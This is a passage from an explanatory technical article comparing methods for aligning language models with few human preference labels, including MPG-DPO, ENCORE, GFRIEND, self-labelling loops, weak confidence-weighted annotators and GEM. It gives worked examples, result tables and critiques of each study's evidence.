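For the first user, letter A scores $0.7\times5 + 0.2\times2 + 0.1\times3 = 4.2$ and letter B scores 2.7. For the second user, A scores 2.9 and B scores 3.9. The users agree about what each letter is like but rank them in opposite order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first user picks A with probability 82% and the second with probability 27%. A shared reward model trained equally on both users' choices would give A a probability of about 54%.

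A single choice narrows the range of possible weights. Letter A leads by 3 points on completeness and trails by 2 on each of the other qualities. If the weights are positive and add up to one, a user whose choices are consistent with them prefers A only when completeness has a weight above 0.4.

That choice also settles other comparisons. A letter C with scores of 3, 3 and 4 beats A on warmth and brevity, but A is still better for anyone who gives completeness a weight above one third. Someone who chose A over B therefore doesn't need to compare A with C. The first choice doesn't determine whether they would prefer A to a letter D with scores of 4, 5 and 2, because A is better only if warmth has a weight below 0.25. Asking the user to compare A with D would therefore be more useful than asking about A and C.

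### Asking only about unresolved trade-offs

Online preference training works in rounds, in which the policy writes new answers and a person compares them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, apply the reasoning about letters C and D to this setting. Their method, MPG-DPO, scores answers on correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality. Each round has five steps:

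1. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. A regression model predicts the five scores of each answer, with a margin of error.
3. The method drops an answer if another one beats it, beyond the margin of error, under every set of weights that fits the user's past choices.
4. From the remaining answers it picks a pair on which those sets of weights disagree. It looks for strong support on both sides, by maximizing the smaller of the two opposing leads.
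5. The user chooses, a scoring model rates both answers, and the policy learns from the labelled pair through DPO.

Each past choice defines an arrow from the rejected answer to the preferred one in the space of the five scores. All combinations of these arrows with non-negative coefficients form what Zhang and colleagues call the preference cone. If the difference between two answers lies inside the cone, past choices already imply which one the user prefers. Because people make mistakes, the method discards a new choice that every remaining set of weights contradicts by more than a fixed threshold.

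Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the number of questions wasted on answers already settled by the learned cone grows only with the square of the logarithm of the total number of questions. The proof doesn't show that the cone matches the user's real preferences, or how many labels a good policy needs.

Every method in the experiments had the same budget of preference labels. These results are win rates, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AlpacaEval 2 is a set of general instructions, and its win rates are adjusted for response length.

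| Method | How it finds a pair to compare | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Samples two answers from the policy | 59.0 | 54.7 |
| XPO | Encourages the policy to explore new kinds of answers | 59.1 | 54.7 |
| APL | Selects pairs by an active-learning rule | 59.1 | 54.9 |
| APL with the five scores | Also favours answers whose scores are hard to predict | 59.4 | 55.1 |
| MPG-DPO | Looks for unresolved trade-offs | 60.7 | 56.0 |

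The lead is one to two points and also appeared with two other models. Much of it comes from learning the user's trade-offs. When the method dropped an answer only if another was better on all five scores, its AlpacaEval 2 result fell to 59.2%, close to that of ordinary online DPO.

These results don't show that the method works with only a few labels. Zhang and colleagues give the budget as three passes over the training prompts, without converting it into a number of comparisons. The method also starts from a stock of earlier comparisons, and it learned more slowly without them. The "user" was another language model, Kimi-K3, which also wrote the instructions for scoring the five qualities, so the scores may suit Kimi-K3 unusually well, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In a further test with three other models as users, the method's lead over the best rival ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 points,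 and was largest on AlpacaEval 2.

### Setting the weights without asking anyone

The weights can also come from the scores themselves. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, work with ten safety rules, such as avoiding stereotypes about race or gender. A language model rates every answer on every rule, and rule $k$ receives the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

Here $H_k$ is the entropy of the ratings under rule $k$ across the whole dataset, and $\tau$, which Li and colleagues set to 2, controls how strongly the weights differ. The formula is the same as for token entropy, but it measures how evenly a rule's ratings are spread over the scale. A rule that gives 90% of answers one rating and 10% another has an entropy of 0.33, while a rule with ten equally common ratings has an entropy of 2.30. The first rule therefore gets 2.7 times the weight of the second.

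The reason for this choice is that, on about 70,000 pairs with human labels, rules with more evenly spread ratings agreed less often with people's choices, with a correlation of −0.93 over the ten rules. On the safety tasks of the first RewardBench, the entropy weights gave an accuracy of 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights set by a small trained network.

Ten rules from one field are limited evidence for a link between entropy and accuracy, and there is no general reason to expect one. A rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, although it can't separate good answers from bad ones. A rule with evenly spread ratings has high entropy but might still rank every pair correctly. Li and colleagues prove that useless rules receive almost no weight in ordinary training, but their proof assumes the point in question,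 that a high-entropy rule fails to rate correct answers higher.

ENCORE isn't a few-shot method either, since its reward model was trained on ratings for all of the roughly 70,000 pairs. Its weighting step can be used with small datasets because it needs no preference labels. But without those labels, it gives every user the same weights, so it couldn't account for differences between the two readers of the landlord letters.

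### Keeping only the answers on which evaluators agree

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid weights in *Less Data, Better Alignment*. They had Mistral-7B write four answers to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of Qwen3-8B with different instructions then scored each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and subtracted up to 0.15 points from all three scores.

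An answer counts as good if its lowest score is at least 7 and as bad if its highest score is at most 4, provided its three scores are close together. Discarding all other answers left 1,871 of the original 54,236, about half of them good and half bad. Mistral-7B was then trained on these with KTO, a method that uses individual answers marked good or bad instead of pairs.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10, the model's score rose from 7.41 to 7.50. Training instead with DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs lowered the score to 7.08, and training on 1,871 randomly chosen answers lowered it to 7.10. GPT-4o also compared the new model with one trained on 10,000 pairs by SimPO, a method related to DPO. It preferred the new model on 50% of 129 prompts and the SimPO model on 27%.

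Agreement among the three evaluators doesn't alone explain this success. Without the fourth copy, the method kept 2,043 answers and scored 7.24, below the untrained model. With the fourth copy, a correction of at most 0.15 points removed fewer than 200 answers and raised the score above the untrained model's. Yao and colleagues found that larger corrections didn't steadily improve the results, and they don't claim that the step is useful in general.

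The method also failed to improve Llama-3.1-8B, whose score fell from 7.85 to 7.80. Mistral-7B's score on the maths questions dropped from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suspect that the conciseness evaluator penalized long derivations. When any evaluator can reject an answer, one criterion that doesn't suit the task can remove good answers.

No human labelled any of these answers, so the study is evidence that a small, strictly filtered dataset can train a policy, but not that a few human preferences can.

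### Criteria without words, overlapping criteria and biased judges

An editor may prefer one paragraph to another for its rhythm but be unable to explain why. If a criterion can't be put into words, it can't be included in a rubric or measured by the rubric's five scores. Xie and colleagues reply that a rubric doesn't need to name everything, because a judge can extend a general criterion by analogy. In one of their cases, a user asked for an Indonesian recipe. Under the heading of fidelity to context, the judge checked whether the answer specified sweet soy sauce, as the cuisine requires, or any soy sauce. This shows that a general criterion can cover a detail it doesn't name. But that detail, unlike rhythm, is easy to name once someone has noticed it.

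Labelled examples might convey such a taste better than a description. The poor result for five examples doesn't rule this out, because the benchmarks measure general quality, which the judge could assess with little help.

Another possible remedy is to revise the rubric's wording. In *RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a policy reviews its own failures, looks for gaps in the rubric that guided its training, and proposes new wording. The next round of DPO uses the same preference pairs, with the revised rubric added to the prompt for part of the training. Compared with an equal amount of further training on the old rubric, the revision had mixed effects, even though the feedback used to produce it included questions from the final test, which should have given it an advantage.

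Overlapping qualities cause a different problem. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a preferred answer that cites primary sources, explains them clearly and is also longer. As with the landlord letters, any of these qualities could explain the label. Which one the model learns hardly matters while they occur together, but it does once training rewards length, because a policy can write long answers without citing anything.

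Wang and colleagues respond by starting from a criterion and building pairs around it. A language model writes prompts for which the criterion should matter and collects 20 answers to each. One judge scores how well each answer meets the criterion, and a second judge scores overall quality without knowing the criterion. Two tests follow:

- Answers that meet the criterion have to score higher with the second judge, by between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. Otherwise the prompt goes.
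- Within a pair, the gap on the criterion has to be at least 60% of the gap in overall quality. A pair with a gap of 2 on the criterion and 5 overall fails, because something else must explain most of the difference.

With 20,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B reached 68.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 66.5% after training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. Each figure comes from a single training run. The saving in human labels is smaller than it looks, because the criteria came from those same 35,000 pairs. In Chinese law, where the criteria came from statutes, the method needed no preference labels and raised the score on one legal benchmark from 41.3 to 47.9.

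The two tests reduce the confusion but can't remove it. The same model served as both judges, so if it rates longer answers as more thorough, it will do so in both roles. Naming a criterion doesn't isolate its effect in training either. Chen and colleagues measured how a written criterion on completeness changed the policy's preference between the two answers in a pair. The change grew with the difference in completeness, as intended, but it also grew about half as fast with the difference in reasoning quality.

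All these methods also depend on the judge. In the 70-pair method, one model writes the criteria, checks them and can then apply them, so a blind spot may go unnoticed at every stage. The best counterargument is that the rubrics also work for other models. Those from Qwen3-32B raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 6.6 points. When Yao and colleagues replaced their evaluators with Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o-mini, between 71% and 75% of the selected answers stayed the same, and the MT-Bench score fell only slightly, from 7.50 to 7.45 or 7.46.

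The quality of the judge still matters. When Zhang and colleagues used a stronger model to score the five qualities, MPG-DPO's lead over online DPO on Arena-Hard grew from 1.4 to 3.5 points. Agreement between models is also only indirect evidence of what people prefer, because models trained on similar text can share biases.

A user could test the judge on a few of their own comparisons, but with so few, this test is imprecise too. If the judge agrees with 16 of 20 labels, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to over 90%.

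## Multiplying a few labels with the model's own judgements

A handful of labels gives only a rough measure of how good a language model is as a judge, but a developer can also use them to improve its judgements. The model can produce thousands of judgements for little more than the cost of running it. The idea is that people need to supply only enough labels to check those judgements or to guide the model at the start.

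GFRIEND has the model judge each labelled pair several times and uses the label to identify the correct judgements. Other methods train a model on the labelled pairs, then use it to label pairs that no person has judged.

### Several verdicts on each labelled pair

GFRIEND trains a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning and then names the better answer instead of giving each answer a number. Zhao and colleagues build it from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, which they first fine-tune on examples of written reasoning. The method then has five steps:

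1. The model judges each labelled pair several times without seeing the label. The prompt, the random seed and the sampling temperature vary, so that the reasoning varies too.
2. Each verdict receives a score of $\exp(-\mathrm{PPL}/\tau)$, where PPL is the perplexity of its reasoning and $\tau$ sets the scale. Confident reasoning scores higher.
3. The score and the human label together place the verdict on one of four levels.
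4. Every accepted verdict forms a training pair with every rejected verdict on the same comparison.
5. The model trains on these pairs through DPO, with more weight on pairs whose levels are further apart.

The levels have these suggested values:

| | Verdict agrees with the label | Verdict disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | Strong accept (2) | Strong reject (−2) |
| Score below the threshold | Weak accept (1) | Weak reject (−1) |

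For example, with $\tau = 5$ and a threshold of 0.5, reasoning with a perplexity of 1.41 scores 0.75 and counts as strong, while a perplexity of 4.64 scores 0.40 and counts as weak. GFRIEND relies on the assumption that confident reasoning tends to be better. GEM, by the same team, relies on a similar assumption when it rewards answers for low entropy.

Suppose the model judges the two letters to the landlord five times. It picks letter A twice, once for the deadline and once for the formal tone, and letter B three times because it is friendlier. The tenant chose A, so the two verdicts for A are accepted and the three for B are rejected. Pairing each accepted verdict with each rejected one gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ training pairs from a single human label, each with a better and a worse judgement. (Zhao and colleagues write this number as a binomial coefficient, which would give 3, but their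 total of 6 is correct.)

The DPO loss of each pair is multiplied by

$$w = \log\big(1 + \exp(\alpha\,|g^+ - g^-|)\big)$$

Here $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the levels of the accepted and rejected verdicts, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the gap between them affects the weight. With $\alpha = 1$, a strong accept paired with a strong reject has a gap of 4 and a weight of about 4.02, while two weak verdicts have a gap of 2 and a weight of about 2.13. Training therefore gives more weight to comparisons where the model can produce both a confident correct verdict and a confident wrong one.

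A comparison produces no pairs when all five verdicts agree. This does no harm if they are all correct, since the model has little left to learn from that comparison. But if the tenant's choice rests on a taste that the model never guesses, all five verdicts are wrong, so there is no correct one to accept and the label has no effect. The method is therefore most likely to lose the labels from which the model could learn most about an unusual user.

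### GFRIEND's results with 3,000 pairs

For general use, Zhao and colleagues trained on 3,000 pairs from a public dataset of 80,000. For medicine, they trained on 3,000 pairs from an online consultation service and tested on another 500. The table gives preference accuracy in percent. PKU-SafeRLHF is a set of comparisons about safety.

| Judge | RewardBench | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | Medicine |
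|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, untrained | 65.0 | 62.9 | 66.4 | 51.0 |
| GFRIEND | 80.4 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 81.0 |

The gain in medicine is the most striking because the untrained model did hardly better than random guessing. The two-point lead over GPT-4o there may be due to chance, since a score based on 500 cases has a margin of error of about three points. The method also worked with other base models, three of which scored about 11 points higher on UltraFeedback than after supervised fine-tuning alone. However, Zhao and colleagues selected the 3,000 pairs in the general training set for quality from a pool of 80,000, which someone with only 3,000 labels couldn't do.

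The ablation, a test with parts of the method removed, is harder to explain:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.6 |
| Without the weights | 66.2 |
| Without the repeated verdicts | 67.9 |
| Full method | 83.9 |

The table doesn't name its test set, though its figures are within a point of the medical ones. Removing the weights lowered the score by almost 18 points, even though the weights differ only modestly. With the suggested levels, the heaviest pair counts less than twice as much as the lightest for any value of $\alpha$, because $1+e^{4\alpha}$ is smaller than $(1+e^{2\alpha})^2$. Each reduced version also scored below an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, a weak baseline that scored 68.5%. If repeated runs confirm these figures, almost all of the advantage comes from combining two parts that achieve little separately.

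A worked example from Zhao and colleagues also shows how little the perplexity score detects. The task was to choose between two titles for a paper on "comprehensive rural revitalization". The fine-tuned model picked the labelled title, partly because that title repeated the word "comprehensive", and scored 0.8, a strong accept. The model without the training in reasoning declined to choose because the better title depended on the paper's focus, and it still scored 0.72. Only comparison with the human label could separate the two outputs. But that comparison covers the final choice and not the argument, so an answer that picks the right title because of a matching keyword passes as easily as one with a good reason.

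### Labelling new answers from a small seed

GFRIEND uses only comparisons labelled by people. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) also have the model label its own answers to new prompts. They started with a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B and trained it with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of the labels in UltraFeedback. They then ran three more rounds of training, with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. In each round, the model wrote two answers to every prompt and labelled one as better, and was then trained on these pairs.

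The labels come from DPO's own expression for the reward. With the change in log-probability $d(x,y)$ now measured from the initial model to the current one, the current model's preference between two new answers is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(x,y_1) - d(x,y_2)\,]\big)$$

and the answer with the larger change gets the label. If training on the seed has tripled the probability of a formal letter and left that of a casual one unchanged, the formal letter wins. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model's confidence in that label is only 53%.

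Comparing the current model's probabilities with the initial model's separates the effect of the seed data from the probabilities the model already assigned. When Kim and colleagues labelled with the current model's probabilities alone, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.8% after one round of training, against 15.1% with the comparison. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses this simpler kind of loop, in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current policy. Such a loop uses no human labels and shifts probability towards answers that were already likely.

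Some of the model's labels are bound to be wrong, so Kim and colleagues soften the doubtful ones. During training, the method finds the 10% of pairs in which the model has the least confidence. For those, 90% of the loss follows the assigned label and 10% follows the opposite one, a technique called label smoothing. A model that judges its own labels will tend to confirm them, so the method estimates confidence with an imitation of a more strongly trained model. It takes the scores that determine the next token's probability and extends their change since the start of the round:

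$$\tilde h = (1+\lambda)\,h_\theta - \lambda\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

If a token's score has risen from 2.0 to 2.4 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the imitation uses 2.6. The calculation needs no extra model, because DPO already computes both sets of scores.

The table compares the result with Zephyr, a model that uses the same base and all of UltraFeedback's labels. Win rates are against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

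| Model | Share of labels | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0% | 4.7 | 7.6 | 6.34 |
| DPO on the seed | 3.3% | 7.7 | 9.0 | 6.81 |
| Spread Preference Annotation | 3.3% | 21.1 | 15.4 | 6.94 |
| Zephyr | 100% | 10.0 | 11.8 | 6.87 |

Most of the improvement came from the model's own labels, which gave a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% even without any treatment of doubtful labels. The comparison with Zephyr does not isolate the effect of the labels, because Zephyr was trained on a fixed set of answers while the new model kept generating new ones to train on. A closer test used the same training rounds with labels from PairRM, a reward model trained on about 500,000 pairs, and gave 11.9%. Kim and colleagues suspect that PairRM became less reliable as the policy's answers moved away from PairRM's training data, whereas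 their own labeller changed along with the policy.

The benefit was much smaller for stronger models. The length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 24.2% with DPO on the seed alone to 25.0%, and that of Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 rose from 27.7% to 28.8%. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, the source of the seed, although Kim and colleagues describe the seed as human-labelled. The experiment therefore shows the method extending a small sample of GPT-4's preferences. The method may work less well with people's choices, which are less consistent.

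### A small annotator whose confidence sets the weights

The labeller doesn't have to be the model in training. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, give the job to a much smaller one, with 125 or 500 million parameters. They replace its last layer with one that outputs a score, fit it to part of a preference dataset under the Bradley–Terry model, and let it label the rest. A larger model then trains on those new labels, and each pair counts in proportion to the annotator's confidence:

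$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(\Delta) - 0.5\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's lead in the annotator's scores. A tie has a weight of 0, a one-point lead 0.46, and a three-point lead 0.91. In one pair from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, both answers are "You're welcome," so the recorded human preference can only be noise. The annotator gave this pair a weight of 0.03.

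Afzali and colleagues used a reward model (for most datasets one from Skywork-Reward-V2) to measure how often the trained model's answer scored higher than the same model's answer before preference training. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70.6% over four datasets with 30% of the human labels, compared with 65.1% after DPO on all of them. For OPT-1.3B, an older and smaller model, the figures were 68.8% and 66.4%, although DPO on all the human labels scored two points higher on the combined HH-RLHF data.

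These results are surprising, because the annotators agreed with people on only 63% to 69% of comparisons. The weighting seems to explain more than the relabelling. In an earlier test with the same two models, unweighted labels from the annotator did about as well as human labels, and training on only the 30% of pairs with the highest confidence raised the score by four to six points. People often label close calls arbitrarily, so dropping those pairs removes noise. A useful control would apply the annotator's weights to the human labels, which might work even better.

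Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once. Their measure also has a weakness, because its baseline can vary with the labels. Before preference training, the model had already learned from the answers those labels marked as better. A direct comparison still supports their conclusion. On each of four datasets, Qwen2.5-7B trained with the weighted labels scored higher than the version trained on human labels for more than half of the prompts.

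The method needs few labels only in comparison with large datasets. After long texts are removed, 30% of HH-RLHF is about 21,000 pairs. With 10%, or about 7,000 pairs, the smallest annotator matched human preferences on only 56.7% of comparisons, so 3,000 labels would probably not be enough to train it on such mixed data. A larger annotator wouldn't help much, since increasing its size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised average agreement only from 62.5% to 65.7%.

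*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) extends the idea to unpaired answers. It uses a small labelled set to find a reward threshold that separates preferred from rejected answers, then labels each unpaired answer by whether its reward is above or below that threshold.

### More pairs, but no more human information

Judgements derived from a few labels add no new information about what the labellers want, because they depend on the labellers only through those labels, though all these methods assume they can stand in for new ones. At one bit per label, Kim and colleagues' 2,000 labels held at most 2,000 bits of this information, and having the model label answers to 58,000 further prompts did not add any. The new pairs add the model's existing knowledge of good answers, in a form that training can use.

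The model's own knowledge can help a good deal when the aim is to please most people. Kim and colleagues also tried their method without a seed of human-labelled pairs, on a version of Mistral-7B that already followed instructions, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.1% to 11.6%. But the win rate after two rounds still depended heavily on the size of the seed, rising from 10.4% with about 500 pairs to 12.4% with 1,000, 16.2% with 2,000 and 18.5% with 6,000, which suggests that the model's judgements could not replace human ones.

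The greater danger is that the labeller copies errors from the seed comparisons. Suppose the longer answer happens to win 16 of 20 seed comparisons. A labeller that learns to favour length will then prefer the longer answer in nearly all of 10,000 new pairs. A hundred new human labels would have exposed the coincidence, but the labeller's own labels reinforce it. *ABC-Align* (2026) notes that model-made labels are wrong systematically, not at random, so adding more of them doesn't average the errors away. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a similar tendency in ordinary training, tracing reward models' biases to slight imbalances in their training data that the usual RLHF procedure magnifies.

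Answers grew longer in Kim and colleagues' experiment, even though they capped the answers used for training at 300 tokens. The average answer had 901 characters before preference training, 1,802 after DPO on the seed, and 2,749 after two rounds of self-labelling. The length-controlled results show that length doesn't explain all of the improvement, but some of the extra detail was false. The model at first correctly said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, went to the University of Michigan. After self-labelling, it wrote a much longer answer that wrongly said his first degree was from Stanford and that he had been *Time* magazine's Person of the Year. The self-labelling loop doesn't check such claims against an outside source.

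Afzali and colleagues tested the copying directly by changing the mix of labels used to train the annotator. When the mix changed from even to 80% helpfulness and 20% harmlessness, the larger model's harmlessness score fell from 60.5% to 56.1%, while its helpfulness score rose from 63.6% to 67.1%. The pairs the annotator labelled were evenly mixed throughout, so the bias came from the seed labels. In another test, they planted labels that favoured harmful answers. As the share of these labels rose from 5% to 20%, the harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1%.

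Confidence weighting gives some protection against the planted labels, which cause a loss of 4.2 points with it and 7.9 without it. It works against errors the annotator is unsure about, but an annotator that has learned a bias from its seed can apply that bias with full confidence. Kim and colleagues' label smoothing has the same limit, since it softens only the least confident tenth of the labels. Label smoothing and imitating a stronger model together added one point to the length-controlled win rate.

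GFRIEND protects best against the model's mistakes, because it checks every verdict against a human label and the mistakes can't spread to unlabelled pairs. But it depends entirely on those labels being right. If the tenant clicks on the wrong letter by accident, GFRIEND treats the model's confident, correct verdicts as strong rejects and can give the largest weight to the pairs that train against them.

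A fixed annotator can also perform poorly once the policy starts to write new answers. When Afzali and colleagues used theirs to label such answers during training, the score on HH-RLHF was 55.1%, compared with 85.3% for a dedicated reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts it was 46.2%, so the trained model did worse than before preference training more often than it did better. Kim and colleagues avoid this by updating the labeller in every round, but each labeller's mistakes then carry over to the next.

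*ABC-Align* concludes that removing a persistent bias requires information from outside the loop, such as human labels set aside to measure and correct the model's errors. Someone with only a few hundred labels would then have fewer left for the seed set. *ABC-Align* also cites a proof that one standard form of this correction, which combines a few true labels with many predicted ones, does worse than using the true labels alone unless the predicted labels correlate closely enough with the true ones. The correlation required depends on the number of labels.

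## Rewarding answers by the entropy of the model's output

Token entropy measures how uncertain a model was at each step of an answer, and GEM uses it to compute a reward. Zhao and colleagues released the method in November 2025 and presented it in the alignment track of AAAI 2026, a large AI conference.

Zhao and colleagues argue that someone who prefers one answer to another has usually weighed several considerations, but the label records only the outcome. They want to recover this weighing, which they describe as multi-dimensional cognitive signals implicit in the preference, from the model's chain of thought. In their view, good reasoning is uncertain at a few decision points and confident at the end. Reasoning that is certain throughout may have followed the obvious path and missed an exception, while reasoning that ends in doubt hasn't settled the question.

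### How GEM scores and trains on its own chains

Zhao and colleagues start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3,000 preference pairs. Training has four steps:

1. The model learns to imitate the preferred answers in a few passes over the data.
2. For each prompt it writes up to five new answers, each with a chain of thought. Random sampling makes the chains differ.
3. GEM calculates the token entropy at every step and combines these values into one score per chain.
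4. An update called SEGA, for self-evaluated group advantage, makes high-scoring chains more probable and low-scoring chains less probable.

The score of a chain $a$ is

$$S(a) = -H_{\mathrm{final}}(a) + \lambda\,\bar H_{\mathrm{top}\text{-}m}(a)$$

Here $H_{\mathrm{final}}$ is the entropy at the tokens that state the final answer, and $\bar H_{\mathrm{top}\text{-}m}$ is the mean entropy of the $m$ most uncertain tokens in the chain. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much this mean counts. Researchers call these uncertain tokens forks because the reasoning could continue in several directions from them.

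Suppose a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. One chain considers which tablets she takes and how her kidneys are, then firmly advises against it. Another goes straight to a firm answer. A third considers the same points as the first but ends undecided. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their scores could look like this:

| Chain | Fork entropy | Final entropy | Score | Score minus group mean |
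|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers alternatives, firm ending | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.60 | +0.48 |
| Few alternatives, firm ending | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| Considers alternatives, undecided ending | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.30 | −0.42 |

The undecided chain scores higher than the one that went straight to its answer only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.82. Zhao and colleagues don't report the $\lambda$ or the $m$ they used, so readers can't tell from the paper how their model would have ranked the three chains.

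The last column contains the advantages, which determine the SEGA update. If $r_i$ is the reward of chain $i$, here simply its score, and $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the $k$ chains for the prompt, then $A_i = r_i - \bar r$ and each training step changes the weights in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x)$ is the change in the weights that raises the probability of chain $i$ fastest. In the example, the update makes the first chain more probable, the second slightly less probable and the third much less probable. Zhao and colleagues also allow a simpler version that uses only the sign of the advantage, which would penalize the second and third chains equally.

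Using all the chains, rather than only the best and the worst, lets the ones in between contribute too, each in proportion to how far its score lies from the group mean. But the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so if all five answers are wrong, the update still makes at least one of them more probable, unless their scores are exactly equal. GEM can drop chains with very low scores beforehand, but that step is optional and uses the same score.

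### GEM's results with 3,000 pairs

The table compares GEM with other methods trained on the same number of pairs. The first three columns show preference accuracy, the fourth agreement with medical preferences, and the last accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All figures are percentages. PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers most often use in the second stage of RLHF. PRO extends DPO to ranked lists, and IPO has the model judge its own answers before DPO.

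| Method | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | RewardBench | Medicine | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 60.2 | 58.1 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 40.1 |
| Reward model and PPO | 61.0 | 59.2 | 59.8 | 72.5 | 44.7 |
| DPO | 66.1 | 64.0 | 63.2 | 70.1 | 50.2 |
| PRO | 68.7 | 65.8 | 65.9 | – | – |
| IPO | 70.4 | 68.1 | 67.3 | – | – |
| GEM | 77.1 | 74.6 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 55.6 |

GEM leads by at least five points in every column. The strength of this evidence for GEM also depends on how well Zhao and colleagues trained the other methods. On MATH, a harder set of problems, GEM solved 10.5% and DPO 8.5%.

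The text describing these results doesn't match the table. On UltraFeedback and RewardBench, the text puts GEM's lead over the PPO model at about 7 to 10 points, but the table shows about 16. The text puts the lead over DPO at "a few points", but the table shows 11 and 12. For medicine, the text gives PPO 70% and DPO 72%, the reverse of their order in the table. GEM comes first in both, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

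The medical preferences came from experts or from heuristic signals, and Zhao and colleagues don't give the proportions, so "expert agreement" may partly be agreement with those heuristics. They also used the 500 test comparisons to decide how long to train, which tends to inflate the final score. With 500 comparisons, the 78.2% score has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points.

With 500 pairs, GEM reached 63.0% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for IPO and 55.5% for PPO. Its accuracy then rose steadily to 75.7% with 3,000 pairs. Zhao and colleagues describe this curve as a test on UltraFeedback, but 75.7% is the average over the three benchmarks in the table, and the UltraFeedback figure is 77.1%. The steady rise does not by itself show that GEM makes good use of each label, because every additional pair also brings a new prompt, for which the model writes and scores up to five more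 chains. Training with 3,000 prompts but labels on only 500 of them would separate the effect of more labels from that of more prompts.

Tests with parts of the method removed give these percentages:

| Version | UltraFeedback | GSM8K | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only, without scored chains or SEGA | 69.0 | 48.3 | 70.5 |
| Fork entropy only, with SEGA | 74.2 | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| Final entropy only, with SEGA | 73.8 | 52.7 | 75.0 |
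| Both entropies, with DPO | 74.5 | 53.4 | 73.0 |
| Both entropies, with SEGA | 77.1 | 55.6 | 78.2 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that both parts of the score are necessary. They report that without the reward for a confident ending, the model sometimes wrote a long chain and never reached an answer, and that without the reward for forks, it answered hastily and began to invent answers. The GSM8K results fit the first observation, since the reward for a confident ending gained 4.4 points on its own and the reward for forks only 1.8.

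The UltraFeedback column is harder to interpret because the two versions gained almost the same amount, 5.2 and 4.8 points, even though one rewarded uncertainty in the chain and the other rewarded certainty at its end. Some of the gain may come from what they share, such as practice in writing out reasoning before an answer. A version trained with random scores instead of entropies would have shown how much of the gain came from these shared features.

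### Where the human label enters

GEM computes the score only from the model's own probabilities. GFRIEND uses the label to determine which of the model's verdicts count as correct, but GEM's formulas for the score and the update don't include the label. Each letter to the landlord would therefore get the same score from the same model whether the tenant preferred letter A or letter B.

Preference labels are used mainly in the initial fine-tuning, where the model imitates the preferred answers and doesn't see the rejected ones. For the landlord letters, the model would learn to write something like letter A, but not that the tenant turned down the friendly tone of letter B. Zhao and colleagues also used labels to decide when to stop training, choosing the number of steps by preference accuracy on a small part of UltraFeedback or on the medical comparisons.

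On UltraFeedback, imitating the preferred answers gave 60.2%, and the full method gave 77.1%. Most of GEM's advantage therefore appears with the later steps, which use hardly any further human information. As with the self-labelling methods, the most likely source is what the model had already learned about good answers. There is little reason to expect GEM to learn unusual preferences, since opposite preferences from two users would change its training only through the examples the model imitates first.

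The formula also reduces the multi-dimensional signals to one number. A low score could reflect uncertainty about a drug dose or about how to close a letter, and the formula treats both the same. By contrast, a rubric that scores completeness and warmth separately keeps the information needed to serve two users with opposite priorities. Zhao and colleagues mention attention and a Bayesian ranking scheme as further components, but neither appears in the formula.

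The reported accuracies also do not test the score directly. Zhao and colleagues measured preference accuracy by prompting the trained model to say which of two answers was better. The results show that training made the model a better judge, but not that people prefer chains with a higher $S$. They could test this by asking people to rank the five chains for each prompt and counting how often the favourite has the highest $S$.

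### Are forks a sign of good reasoning?

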